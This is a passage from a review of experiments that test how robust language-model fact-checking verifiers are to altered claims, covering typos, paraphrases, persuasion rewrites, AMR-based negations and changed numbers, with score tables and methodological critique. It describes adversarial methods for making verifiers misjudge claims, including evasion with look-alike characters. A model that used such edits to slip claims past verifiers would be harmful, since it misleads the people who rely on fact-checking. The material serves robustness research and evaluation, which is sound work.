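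A second experiment on FEVER offers a check because it varies the kind of edit while keeping the claims and verifiers the same. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) and versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as verifiers on the dataset. They used only the 6,666 test claims labelled true or false and supplied the correct evidence. Their edits included noise and fluent rewriting.

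| Change | RoBERTa (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Dictionary synonyms | 84.5 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Character errors | 86.9 | 84.7 | 87.9 |
| Swapped words | 92.9 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| Translation to German and back | 92.2 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| Informal rewriting by a language model | 90.1 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91.2 | 86.7 | 87.6 |

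The ranking reverses here too, though narrowly. RoBERTa leads Mistral by 2.9 points on raw claims but trails it by 1.0 when the claims contain character errors. These errors lower RoBERTa's score by 7.4 points and Mistral's by 3.5, close to the drops of 6.3 and 3.7 that FactEval gives when claims with contractions are the baseline. The two experiments differ in their labels and amount of noise, so some of the agreement may be chance, but together they suggest that typing errors lower a BERT-type verifier's score by well under the 19 points in FactEval's headline figures.

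Character errors harm RoBERTa more than twice as much as a paraphrase does, while the two harm Mistral about equally. Dictionary synonyms do the most harm to all three verifiers, perhaps because a synonym that fits one sense of a word can be wrong in context. In FactEval, for instance, the film title "A Good Day to Die Hard" became "A nice Day to Die Hard". *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a similar order for the related task of marking students' answers with a language model. Synonyms lowered the model's reliability most, typos lowered it less, and paraphrases had little effect or helped slightly.

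Leite and colleagues repeated the test on FEVEROUS, a related benchmark whose claims are about three times as long and come with more evidence. There, none of the edits in the table lowered any verifier's score by more than 3.7 points. Rewrites that used persuasion techniques, such as vague wording or appeals to popularity, lowered scores considerably more on both benchmarks.

Raw accuracy on FEVER may also depend on familiar phrasing. Leite and colleagues trained RoBERTa without any evidence, and it labelled 81.4% of the test claims correctly, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. It must have relied on patterns in the claims or on facts learned in earlier training. Paraphrasing the claims lowered its score to 75.7%. A verifier fine-tuned on a benchmark can therefore get part of its lead on the raw claims from wording patterns that paraphrasing removes.

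### Fluent rewriting of scientific claims

The newest models tested this way were in an October 2026 experiment on multimodal verification, where the evidence is an image. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models claims from scientific papers, each paired with an image of a table or figure, and asked whether the image supported or refuted the claim. The models came from five families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, and had 2 to 38 billion parameters.

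Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the claims as researchers might ask it to: correcting the grammar, improving the flow, matching a conference's style, sounding more convincing to reviewers, or sounding more cautious. In a separate test, it inserted a single word that language models tend to overuse, either a decorative one, such as "noteworthy", or a cautious one, such as "seemingly". It was told to keep the facts unchanged, and most of the rewrites that people checked did.

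Every claim in the dataset comes with two images, one that supports it and an altered copy that refutes it. Paired accuracy is the share of claims for which a model gives the correct verdict on both. A model that always answers "support" would be correct on half of the images but have a paired accuracy of zero. Random guessing would give 0.25. The measure applies the idea of the contrast set to evidence and shows whether the verdict depends on the image.

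| Model | Original claims | Grammar corrected | More convincing | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.610 | 0.585 | 0.565 | 0.557 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.338 | 0.296 | 0.294 | 0.273 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.208 | 0.190 | 0.193 | 0.135 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.037 |
| Mean of all 11 models | 0.410 | 0.407 | 0.400 | 0.390 |

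The 11 models and seven kinds of rewriting gave 77 comparisons with the original claims, and only five showed a statistically significant change in paired accuracy. Accuracy fell in four of these, three for Gemma 4 31B and one for InternVL3-8B, and rose in the fifth, for Kimi-VL. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to changes of style.

That conclusion is fair for the average accuracy of the better models, but the weaker ones provide little evidence for it. InternVL3-2B answers "support" to nearly everything, so rewriting can hardly lower its paired accuracy, and two other models score about 0.26 or lower. A loss can also be real without being statistically significant. Cautious rewriting lowered InternVL3-38B's score by 6.5 points, which was not significant, while a smaller loss of 5.3 points for Gemma 4 31B was. Wu and colleagues had results for InternVL3-38B on only part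 of the data. The mean loss over all 11 models is 2.0 points for cautious rewriting and 0.3 for corrected grammar.

### Probabilities that move while verdicts stay

Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times on every claim and image, with random sampling, and treated the share of "support" answers as the probability of that answer. The final verdict depends on whether this probability is above or below 0.5.

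Cautious rewriting raised the probability of "support" in all 11 models, whether the image supported the claim or refuted it. When the image refuted the claim, the average rise ranged from 0.024 to 0.090 across models, and inserting a single cautious word raised the probability by 0.014 to 0.037. In six models, rewriting a claim to convince reviewers lowered the probability of "support" when the image supported the claim.

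Some of this shift is correct, because a cautious claim asserts less and is therefore compatible with more evidence. For example, a table that gives 31% refutes "30%" but supports "roughly 30%". Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3-VL-8B by removing the rewrites that placed a cautious word just before a number, unit or comparison. The average rise with refuting images fell only from 0.045 to 0.044. Hedging a number therefore can't account for the whole shift, although a hedge elsewhere in a sentence can also weaken a claim.

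Verdicts mostly stay the same because the models usually give the same answer in nearly all ten runs. If a rewrite raises the probability of "support" from 0.1 to 0.2, the verdict is still "refute". The same rewrite could change the verdict on a harder claim that starts at 0.4.

The average shift doesn't show how much individual claims moved. A mean rise of 0.05 could come from every claim rising by 0.05, or from one claim in 18 rising by 0.9. Large jumps do occur, as when cautious rewriting of a claim about the number of bacterial categories in clinical samples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's probability of "support" from 0 to 0.9, which happened to correct its verdict.

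Between 2.4% and 16.8% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model, the rewrite and the kind of image. Random sampling would have flipped some of them without any rewriting. If a model has a 60% chance of answering "support" on each run, and at least five such answers in ten runs make the verdict "support", two batches of ten runs will give different verdicts 28% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't report a second run on the original claims, but correcting the grammar changes a claim so little that its flip rate gives a rough idea of the noise. With refuting images, correcting the grammar flipped 5.7% of Gemma 4 31B's verdicts and cautious rewriting flipped 11.8%, so the cautious wording may not have caused about half of the flips in the second group.

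The shifts matter most to developers who use the probability itself, for example to pass uncertain claims to a person or to reward another model during training. These developers would see an effect of style that is largely missing from a table of verdicts.

### Why the two results differ

Mamta and Cocarascu conclude that verifiers severely lack robustness to simple changes, while Wu and colleagues call theirs robust. They disagree partly because they tested different edits. The largest losses in FactEval follow heavy LEET, look-alikes and jumbled words, none of which Wu and colleagues tried. When the edits are gentler, the results differ less than the conclusions do. Few-shot Mistral loses two points to contractions in FactEval, the verifiers of Leite and colleagues lose three or four to paraphrases, and the multimodal models lose two on average to cautious rewriting.

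The effect of model generation is harder to isolate, because none of these experiments ran old and new models on the same noisy claims. Newer models may handle typing errors better, but Wu and colleagues tested only clean text. Their task also differs from FactEval's in that the evidence is an image and there are two labels instead of three, with no "not enough information" option. Many of the models also start from low scores, which have less room to fall.

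None of the three experiments includes a closed frontier model from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that a single adversarial paraphrase caused GPT-5 to miss about 10% of the factual questions it had answered correctly. GPT-5 answered those questions without being given evidence, so the task is a poor substitute for verification.

### Edits that people make when they share claims

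A robustness score is most useful if the altered claims resemble those the verifier will have to check. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) list six kinds of edit found in misinformation that fact-checkers handle: changes of capitalisation, typos and slang, negation, replaced names, rewriting by a language model, and changes of dialect. Their example of a dialect change is a claim that Covid-19 is only as deadly as seasonal flu, rewritten in Jamaican Patois. Negating a claim or replacing a name can alter its meaning, but the other four edits are changes of wording.

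Judged against this list, typos are the most realistic part of FactEval. Its phonetic spellings also come from human writing, though people may seldom respell half the words in a sentence. Few people would jumble a claim at random or add "and true is true" three times. Someone trying to evade a filter might use LEET or look-alike characters, so a platform that expects such evasion should take those results seriously. A newsroom that checks politicians' speeches can give them little weight, and fluent rewriting is a better test for its purposes.

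Even a realistic type of edit, such as a typo, may be applied in an unrealistic way. *perturber* (2026), a software service for altering text, offers both typos made by fixed rules and typos that a language model writes to look human. According to its documentation, the two may degrade models differently. FactEval is also limited because it adds social-media noise to FEVER's claims, which Thorne and colleagues produced by altering Wikipedia sentences and which nobody had posted.

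Magomere and colleagues started from real posts, but they tested claim matching, the task of finding an existing fact-check for a new version of a claim. They scored each search method from 0 to 100 by how near the top of its results the right fact-check appeared. Typos lowered the score of one BERT-type search model by 14 to 16 points, and putting the whole claim in capitals lowered it by 35, because that model treats capital and small letters as different characters. Two search models built on Mistral 7B lost less than one point to either edit. Magomere and colleagues suggest that larger models and training data with more social-media text may explain the difference. Having a language model rewrite the claim did little harm to any of the 12 search methods and often helped, apparently because it brought the claim closer to the wording of the fact-check.

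This agrees with the verification experiments, in which misspelling harmed BERT-type models more than larger language models. The evidence is indirect because finding a related document is a different task from judging whether it supports a claim. Verifiers have not yet been tested in a comparable way on dialects or on claims written in capitals, both of which Magomere and colleagues found in ordinary use.

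Rewriting claims before the search can repair some of this weakness without changing the model. When Magomere and colleagues had GPT-4o put each claim in a standard form first, a BERT-type model's score on claims with typos rose from 68 to 78, about the same as its score on the clean versions. The same step did not help a search model built on Mistral 7B, which already scored 98. A verifier that fails on misspelled claims might also work well if another program corrects the spelling first, in which case testers should score the two together.

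## Experiments that change what the claim says

A verifier can pass a test of typos or paraphrases by keeping its verdict. When testers insert a "not", add a detail or replace a number, it must check whether the evidence still leads to the same verdict. If such a change doesn't affect the correct verdict, language models not fine-tuned for verification tend to score almost as well as on unedited claims. They do much worse on negations and hedges that change the correct verdict, although they catch most plainly wrong numbers.

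### Editing a claim through a graph of its meaning

AdvERSEM, a method by Dhole and colleagues, edits a graph of the claim's meaning and then turns the graph back into a sentence. The graph is an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), whose nodes stand for concepts and whose edges stand for the relations between them. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) explains that sentences with the same meaning but different grammar share one graph. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses the example "The boy wants to go". The top node is "want", with one edge leading to the boy and another to "go". The graph for "The boy does not want to go" is the same, except that a relation called polarity is attached to "want" to mark the negation. If polarity were attached to "go" instead, the graph would mean that the boy wants not to go.

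The language model GPT-4o carries out all four steps:

1. It parses the claim into a graph, guided by ten worked examples adapted from the official AMR guidelines.
2. It edits the graph. The prompt describes the edit and states which label the new claim should have.
3. It turns the edited graph into a sentence, again with ten examples to follow.
4. It compares the new sentence with the original. Dhole and colleagues discard a label-flipping claim if the two don't contradict each other, and a label-preserving one if they do.

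Using the graph makes the changes more systematic, but no formal rule governs the editing, so the changes aren't guaranteed to be correct. Dhole and colleagues wrote 17 kinds of graph edit and set aside those whose effect on the label they couldn't predict, such as turning a claim into a rhetorical question. The remaining edits include the following.

| Edit | Example | Intended label |
|---|---|---|
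| Add a topic | "according to demographic trends" added to a population figure | Same |
| Add a source | "according to industry insiders" added to a claim about a film | Same |
| Add a smaller event | "and it was released in 2015" added to a claim about an album | Same |
| Shift the focus | "There is not a natural element that goes by the name of Moscovium" becomes "Moscovium does not exist naturally" | Same |
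| Add a doubting hedge | "The general public doubts that" placed before a claim about a screenwriter | Opposite |
| Add "not" | An engineer "did not work at Intel for more than 20 years" | Opposite |
| Negate with a scalar adverb | "Eurotas is definitely not a minor river of Laconia" | Opposite |
| Insert a weakening word | "Exotic Birds hardly rejected being an opening band" | Opposite |

Adding detail to a supported claim can change its label, because the evidence must also back the addition. If the evidence gives no release date for the album, a claim that includes one goes beyond the evidence. A false claim stays false whatever anyone adds to it. Dhole and colleagues describe their check on label-preserving edits as requiring each claim to entail the other, which would catch an unsupported release date. But the prompt they published tests only whether the two claims are consistent, so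 the date would pass.

The check also removes claims very unevenly. GPT-4o could add a topic to almost every training claim from FEVER 2.0, and 69% of the claims yielded a version that passed. For scalar-adverb negations, the figure was 25%. GPT-4o added a "not" to 68% of the claims, but only 7% yielded a version that passed, which is odd because inserting "not" usually contradicts the original. Dhole and colleagues don't explain this. Whatever the reason, the surviving claims are an unusual selection from the raw set.

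### Results on AdvERSEM-Test

To get a cleaner test, Dhole and colleagues applied the edits to the first 20 claims of their FEVER 2.0 test set and corrected the results by hand. The resulting set, AdvERSEM-Test, has 200 claims in 11 groups, six that preserve the label and five that flip it. The untrained models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The two middle columns below show their published scores, pooled by kind of change.

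| Model | Raw FEVER 2.0 | Label-preserving (120 claims) | Label-flipping (80 claims) | All 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.833 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.821 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.773 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.792 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.731 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.767 |

Llama is more accurate than Gemini on the raw claims (0.792 to 0.731) but less accurate on the altered ones (0.680 to 0.767). Gemini gets about 17 more of the 200 altered claims right than Llama does, and about 14 of those are claims whose label flipped. Of the 17 claims to which testers added a "not", Gemini judged 15 correctly and Llama 10.

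GPT-4o has the best raw accuracy and the best score on label-preserving changes, but it is well behind Gemini and GPT-4o mini on label-flipping changes. A tester who only added topics and sources would have ranked it joint first for robustness with GPT-4o mini. Its weakness extends beyond the disputable cases, since leaving out the doubting hedges, whose labels are the most open to dispute, raises its label-flipping score only from 0.57 to 0.59.

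A score near 0.5 more likely reflects a mixture of changed and unchanged verdicts than guessing. If GPT-4o was as accurate on the 20 source claims as on the whole raw set, it would score about 0.17 by never changing its verdict when a claim is flipped and about 0.83 by always changing it. Its actual score of 0.57 would correspond to changing its verdict on roughly 60% of the flipped claims.

That estimate depends on an assumption because the two sets don't contain the same claims. The raw scores cover 78 claims, and the altered claims all come from 20 of them. Dhole and colleagues don't report accuracy on those 20 alone. Llama's raw lead over Gemini amounts to about four claims, so the reversal illustrates how the scores can diverge but is weak evidence about which model is better.

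The summary table in the AdvERSEM paper gives a different impression of Llama, apparently because a misprint put four numbers in the wrong cells. It lists Llama's macro and micro averages on AdvERSEM-Test as 0.792 and 0.766, and its raw accuracy as 0.652 on FEVER 2.0 and 0.680 on AVeriTeC. The paper's detailed results instead give 0.652 and 0.680 as the two averages on AdvERSEM-Test, and 0.766 as the raw accuracy on AVeriTeC. Llama's scores on the individual edits also pool to 0.680. By elimination, 0.792 would be its raw accuracy on FEVER 2.0, but no other table confirms this.

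The error reverses the finding. In the table as printed, Llama is the least accurate untrained model on raw claims and the most robust on AdvERSEM-Test. With the cells corrected, it is the least robust of the four, although it scores higher than Gemini on the raw set that the altered claims came from.

### The automatically altered claims

Dhole and colleagues also altered their entire FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC test sets without correcting the altered claims by hand. On AVeriTeC, the two kinds of change had extremely different effects.

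| Model | Raw AVeriTeC | Mean of six label-preserving edits | Scalar-adverb negation | Inserted weakening word | Doubting hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.880 | 0.83 | 0.043 | 0.235 | 0.290 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.76 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.279 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.786 | 0.78 | 0.333 | 0.457 | 0.290 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.766 | 0.76 | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.327 |

GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 0.880 on raw claims to 0.043, or about one correct verdict in 23, on scalar-adverb negations. The raw set has 120 claims, but only 24 negations of this type passed the automatic check. GPT-4o's accuracy on the raw claims behind those 24 is unknown, so the difference should not be read as a loss of 84 points on the same claims.

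The score also has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have ignored the adverb and kept its original verdict, which would give a score of roughly 12%. Or the edits may have failed to reverse the meaning, in which case keeping the verdict would be correct but would be scored as wrong. The second probably accounts for part of the drop, because when Dhole and colleagues had human annotators check 33 label-flipping claims, the annotators agreed with the intended label for only 13. On the hand-corrected AdvERSEM-Test, GPT-4o scored 0.526 on the same type of edit.

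GPT-4o was inconsistent under either explanation. In the checking step, it labeled each of these 24 claims as contradicting its original, but as a verifier it then seems to have given both claims in most pairs the same verdict.

### Changing the numbers in a claim

A claim with a changed figure is easier to label than a hedged one, since the evidence usually states the right value. Dhole and colleagues changed some dates and numbers, but they seem to have tested only about seven such claims with flipped labels in FEVER 2.0, judging by the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are all multiples of one seventh. Aarnes and Setty provide better evidence from two larger experiments, reported in *NumPert* (2025) and *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026). Both used altered claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real numerical claims that fact-checking organisations have investigated.

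Both experiments use the same six kinds of change.

| Change | True claim that stays true | True claim that becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | "3.5%" becomes "three point five percent" | "3.5%" becomes "thirty-five percent" |
| Approximation | "50 years" becomes "about 50 years" | "50 years" becomes "about 5 years" |
| Range | "25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent" | "25 percent" becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" |
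| Random value | None | "12 points" becomes "47 points" |
| Negative value | None | "5%" becomes "-5%" |
| Masking | None | "3.5%" becomes "####" |

The first three changes make a good comparison because the same claim can have a true version and a false one in nearly the same words. Aarnes and Setty give the verifier the claim along with evidence, from which they removed the fact-checkers' own summaries of the verdict. In the 2025 experiment, they also checked the altered claims by hand.

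Neither experiment turns a false claim into a true one. Aarnes and Setty explain that a claim can be false for several reasons, so correcting its number may not make it true. Every claim whose label flips in these tests therefore becomes false, and a verifier that always answered "false" would get all of them right. AdvERSEM has less of this problem because it flips labels in both directions.

The table shows results for prompts that contain no examples. The GPT-5 column comes from the 2025 experiment and the others from the 2026 one.

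| Claims | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5.4 Pro (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true | 76.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 85.6 |
| Original, false | 95.2 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 95.2 |
| Digits to words, still true | 77.0 | 81.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| Digits to words, made false | 86.4 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 |
| Approximation, still true | 75.3 | 77.0 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
| Approximation, made false | 93.5 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 88.6 |
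| Range, still true | 73.4 | 82.4 | 74.3 | 81.0 |
| Range, made false | 92.0 | 93.4 | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| Random value, made false | 89.2 | 90.1 | 92.1 | 86.4 |
| Negative value, made false | 33.3 | 39.2 | 53.9 | 36.0 |
| Masked, made false | 19.7 | 17.0 | 19.6 | 16.2 |

When a random value, range or approximation makes a true claim false, GPT-5.4 Pro rejects the claim 90% to 93% of the time. It rejects only 39% of the altered claims with a negative value and 17% of those with masked digits. GPT-5's results in the 2025 experiment were very similar. GPT-5.4 Pro improved most clearly on claims that remain true when given a range, where accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, though the two experiments used slightly different sets of claims.

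GPT-5.4 Pro scores higher on most ordinary wrong numbers than on the original true claims. The model calls 22% of the original true claims false, perhaps because some evidence is inconclusive without the fact-checkers' summary. If it answers "false" again after the number changes, that answer is now correct, so the higher scores don't mean that altering a claim makes it easier to verify.

Averaging a verifier's scores on the true and false versions of the same change removes the advantage of favoring one answer, because a verifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. For digits written as words, GPT-5.4 Pro averages 84% and Qwen3-32B 81%, a difference of 3 points. On the false versions alone, they score 86% and 79%, a difference of 7 points.

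The effect was stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the 2025 experiment, when Aarnes and Setty ran it with extended reasoning switched off. It rejected 93% of the false ranges, the best result of any model without examples, but accepted only 44% of the true ones. GPT-4o mini rejected only 75% of the false ranges but accepted 80% of the true ones, which gave it a higher average, 77% against 69%. A newsroom that relied on the label-flipping score would choose a verifier that rejects most true claims containing a range.

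Qwen3-32B also has slightly higher raw accuracy than GPT-5.4 Pro but lower accuracy on label-flipping changes, which turn true claims into false ones. Weighting each model's scores on true and false original claims by the number of each gives raw accuracies of about 92% for Qwen3-32B and 90% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Across all label-flipping changes, Aarnes and Setty report 68% for Qwen3-32B and 74% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

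That reversal might disappear if models were scored on how often they judge both claims in a pair correctly. For approximations made false, the two scores imply that GPT-5.4 Pro is right on both the original and the altered claim in 71% to 78% of pairs, and Qwen3-32B in 74% to 86%. These ranges assume that accuracy on the claims suitable for approximation equals accuracy on all true claims. Qwen3-32B may therefore be better by this measure, because GPT-5.4 Pro rejects more of the original true claims. The published results don't include the paired counts needed to check this.

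### Sets in which most claims are already false

Changing the number in a claim changes its meaning but not always its label. A claim that is false because it overstates a figure will stay false with most other figures. All the untrained models in the table above score at least 88% on altered claims of this kind, usually within a few points of their score on the original false claims. Such claims are therefore a poor test of whether a verifier responds to the new number.

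Average scores from these experiments can also hide failures. Aarnes and Setty tested the smaller Qwen3-8B on Spanish fact-checks, where about 96% of the test claims were false. It scored 97% on claims whose number had been replaced with a different value, excluding random replacements. But 5,578 of those claims were already false before the edit, and only 553 had been true. Its accuracy was 74% across all claims that an edit turned from true to false, and 35% on those with a negative value.

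Even the 74% overstates Qwen3-8B's performance, because it excludes answers that didn't follow the required format. The model gave such answers for three quarters of the label-flipping claims in Spanish, and counting them as errors would lower its score to 18%. The models in the main comparison made this mistake much less often. On label-flipping claims from QuanTemp, about 3% of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers and 4% of Qwen3-32B's were unusable, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

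### How examples in the prompt shift verdicts

In the 2025 experiment, as in FactEval, worked examples could raise raw accuracy while lowering the score on altered claims. Aarnes and Setty gave Llama 3.3 70B two ordinary worked examples, one true and one false. Its accuracy rose from 87% to 92% on original true claims and from 94% to 96% on original false ones. It also accepted 85% of the approximations that were still true, up from 72%. But its accuracy fell from 82% to 58% on false ranges and from 69% to 46% on false numbers written as words. Someone choosing a prompt by its accuracy on the original claims would have picked the one that misses more wrong numbers.

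A different prompt, with one false claim for each of the six changes, pushed verdicts the other way. One example gave an inflation rate of "-2.9%" where the evidence gave 2.9%. With extended reasoning on, this prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on negative values from 59% to 88%. But it lowered accuracy on original true claims from 72% to 63%, and on approximations that were still true from 68% to 58%. Some of the improvement came because the examples made the model stricter about numbers in general, including those in true claims.

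The models' reasoning shows the same shift. One altered claim put New York's federal aid at $13,200 per Covid-19 case, but the figure in the evidence was $12,000. Without the examples, Gemini treated the discrepancy as minor and called the claim essentially true, but with them it rejected the claim because the figures didn't match. Many human fact-checkers would hesitate over whether a 10% error makes a claim false, so a verifier's score on such claims depends partly on how strictly the tester treats numerical errors.

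Larger numerical errors are easier to catch. Aarnes and Setty grouped Qwen3-8B's results by how far the altered value was from the original. The model's error rate was 12% when the two values were within 10% of each other and about 3% when they differed by more than 100%. The groups include claims that were already false before the change, so the error rate is probably higher for true claims made false by a small change.

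### Whether a claim with masked digits is false

The lowest scores in both experiments are for masked digits, and they come from a disputable convention of labeling masked claims false. "The unemployment rate fell to ####" gives no figure that the evidence could contradict. Under FEVER's three labels, NOTENOUGHINFO would be a natural choice. Aarnes and Setty dropped QuanTemp's third label, which is for conflicting evidence, so the masked claim has to be true or false. In the 2026 paper, they note that masking differs from the other changes because it makes a claim false by omission.

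The models mostly responded as if the hidden number were correct. GPT-5.4 Pro called 78% of the true claims true in their original form and 83% when the number was masked. It called 95% of the false claims false in their original form and 97% when the number was masked. One masked claim was that a state government had spent more than a hidden sum on vehicles. Gemini 2.5 Flash found a figure of over $11 million in the evidence, treated the masking symbols as a placeholder for it and answered "true". This is a sensible way to read a document with a blank in it, and the basic prompt included no instructions for missing numbers.

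The convention of counting masked claims as false has some merit. A verifier shouldn't certify a claim whose central figure is missing, because filling in the gap means confirming a statement that the speaker never made. If the labels were "attributable" and "not attributable", as in Seo and colleagues' scheme, the second would be right for most masked claims. But the prompt asked whether the claim was true or false, so a low score shows that the model didn't adopt the testers' convention and is only weak evidence that it can't compare numbers. Training results support this, since models learned to call masked claims false only when their training data included masked examples.

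The convention has a large effect on the overall result. Without the masked claims, GPT-5.4 Pro averages about 87% across the other five changes, weighted by the number of test claims, compared with the published 74%. The estimate is approximate because the published average excludes unusable answers. The same calculation gives about 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 82% for Qwen3-32B, so GPT-5.4 Pro still leads Qwen3-32B.

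Errors on negative values deserve more weight as evidence of a real fault. If a company's earnings rose by 5%, a verifier should reject the claim that they changed by -5%. Aarnes and Setty found that models often dismissed the minus sign as a typo or a misplaced hyphen. That is reasonable for an unemployment rate, which can't be negative, but not for growth or inflation. The test set has only 52 negative-value claims made from true ones, and it would be useful to separate those in which a negative value makes sense.

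### Changing the number in the evidence

The last experiment in the 2026 paper avoids unnatural claims by using VitaminC, a dataset built around revisions to Wikipedia that pairs each claim with a sentence from before a revision and one from after it. Aarnes and Setty selected revisions that changed a number and reversed the correct verdict, which gave 5,227 pairs. As with the paired images of Wu and colleagues, a verifier that always gave the same answer would get no pair fully right.

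Untrained Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict on both sentences in 84% of the pairs. It made both kinds of error about equally often, wrongly rejecting the supporting sentence in 8.8% of pairs and wrongly accepting the refuting one in 8.4%. On QuanTemp, it detected only 70% of the false numbers written as words, even with unusable answers excluded.

The difference may have more to do with the amount of text the model has to read than with arithmetic. The evidence in VitaminC is a single sentence with a median length of 26 words, while QuanTemp's has a median of 535 words. In the 2025 experiment, the prompts that Qwen3-32B misjudged were also longer on average than those it judged correctly, by 65% for approximations. Its reasoning was longer in those cases too, which Aarnes and Setty attribute to "overthinking", although difficult claims could produce both long reasoning and wrong answers. The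 two datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of length. That would require testing the same altered claims with short and long versions of the evidence.

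## What training on altered claims does to each score

Developers can use altered claims to train a verifier as well as to test it. In experiments so far, this training has greatly improved performance on the kinds of change it included, usually with little loss of raw accuracy. The improvement often doesn't extend to other kinds of change, and a verifier can become worse at handling them.

### Why robustness might cost accuracy

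In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that training an image classifier to withstand small changes can lower its accuracy on unchanged images. Faint patterns in the pixels can help predict the correct label, but an attacker can reverse them without visibly altering the picture. To withstand the attack, a classifier has to ignore those patterns, so it loses whatever accuracy they provided.

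This argument depends on the change preserving the correct label. When a change flips the label, the verifier must detect the altered word or number and compare it with the evidence. If the evidence is enough to judge both versions of the claim, a verifier that makes this comparison can label both correctly, so a higher score on altered claims doesn't require a lower score on the originals.

Training on altered claims could still lower raw accuracy by making shortcuts less reliable. Leite and colleagues' RoBERTa model, for instance, could label most FEVER claims correctly without seeing any evidence. If the training data contains pairs of nearly identical claims with opposite labels, a verifier can't learn to rely on wording alone, and it may lose some accuracy on a benchmark where wording predicts the label. It could also learn to label any claim that looks edited as false, which would fit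 Tramèr and colleagues' argument that training against one kind of error increases the other.

### Training on altered numbers

The clearest evidence comes from a 2026 experiment in which Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on numerical claims from QuanTemp. They used QLoRA, a method that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small sets of additional weights. They trained one version only on original claims, one on equal numbers of original and altered claims, and one only on altered claims. The altered claims covered all six kinds of change, including ranges, approximations and masked digits.

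| Test claims | No training (%) | Original claims only (%) | Original and altered claims (%) | Altered claims only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true | 86.35 | 95.83 | 93.18 | 94.70 |
| Original, false | 94.30 | 96.75 | 97.40 | 95.45 |
| True, made false | 62.80 | 8.65 | 97.67 | 98.74 |
| True, still true | 84.92 | 95.78 | 91.38 | 94.49 |
| False, still false | 94.83 | 97.13 | 98.05 | 96.84 |

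Training on original claims alone raised accuracy on the true originals to 95.83% but lowered it to 8.65% on true claims that an edit had made false. The model was not simply answering "true" every time, which would have scored 100% and 0% on these two groups, because it also rejected 96.75% of the false originals. It had learned to tell the original true and false claims apart without relying much on the numbers in them. If it had kept its verdict after every edit, it would have scored about 4% on the claims made false, close to its actual score.

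The model's score of 95.78% on true claims that stayed true is weak evidence that it understood the rewording, because it only had to keep its old verdict. A pooled robustness score would also hide much of the failure. Most of the altered test claims were false before and after the edit, so the model would still score about 80% overall.

Adding altered claims to the training data raised accuracy on claims that the alterations made false to 97.67%, or 916 more correct verdicts out of 1,029. Raw accuracy on the original claims, weighted by the number of true and false ones, fell only from 96.5% to 96.1%. The model made three more errors on these 879 claims overall, with seven more on true claims and four fewer on false ones. Accuracy fell more on true claims that stayed true after alteration, with 24 more errors on 545 claims, but the model was still more accurate on them than the untrained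 model.

Aarnes and Setty attribute this loss to the original claims in the training mix, because the model trained only on altered claims recovered most of it. This explanation is incomplete, since the model trained only on original claims scored best on true claims that stayed true. The model trained only on altered claims also accepted more of the false originals, so it may have recovered part of the loss by answering "true" more readily. Each result comes from a single training run, and differences of this size could change if the training were repeated.

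The training method also mattered. Aarnes and Setty tried soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains 20 vectors placed before its input. After training on the same mixture of original and altered claims, the model detected only 36% of the claims that had been altered to make them false, fewer than it did without training. They did not adjust the training settings for this method, so other settings might have improved the result.

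Part of the improvement also comes from learning the testers' convention that a claim with masked digits is false. After training, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 88% on label-flipping changes, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which did not have this training. Without the masked claims, the small model scores about 85% and GPT-5.4 Pro about 87%. The trained 8B model still leads, at 97%.

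The trained model's lead probably reflects some real comparison of numbers. It accepted 89% of the true claims with phrases like "about 50 years" and rejected 96% of the false ones with phrases like "about 5 years". A model that had only learned to recognise edited text would give both versions the same label. As further evidence, Aarnes and Setty note that training helped most when the new number was close to the original. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points when the numbers were within 10% of each other, and by 2.9 points when they differed by more than 100%. But the untrained model had made more errors on the close numbers, so it had more room to improve. Training removed about 62% of the errors on the closest numbers and 88% on the most distant ones, which weakens this argument.

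### Changes left out of training

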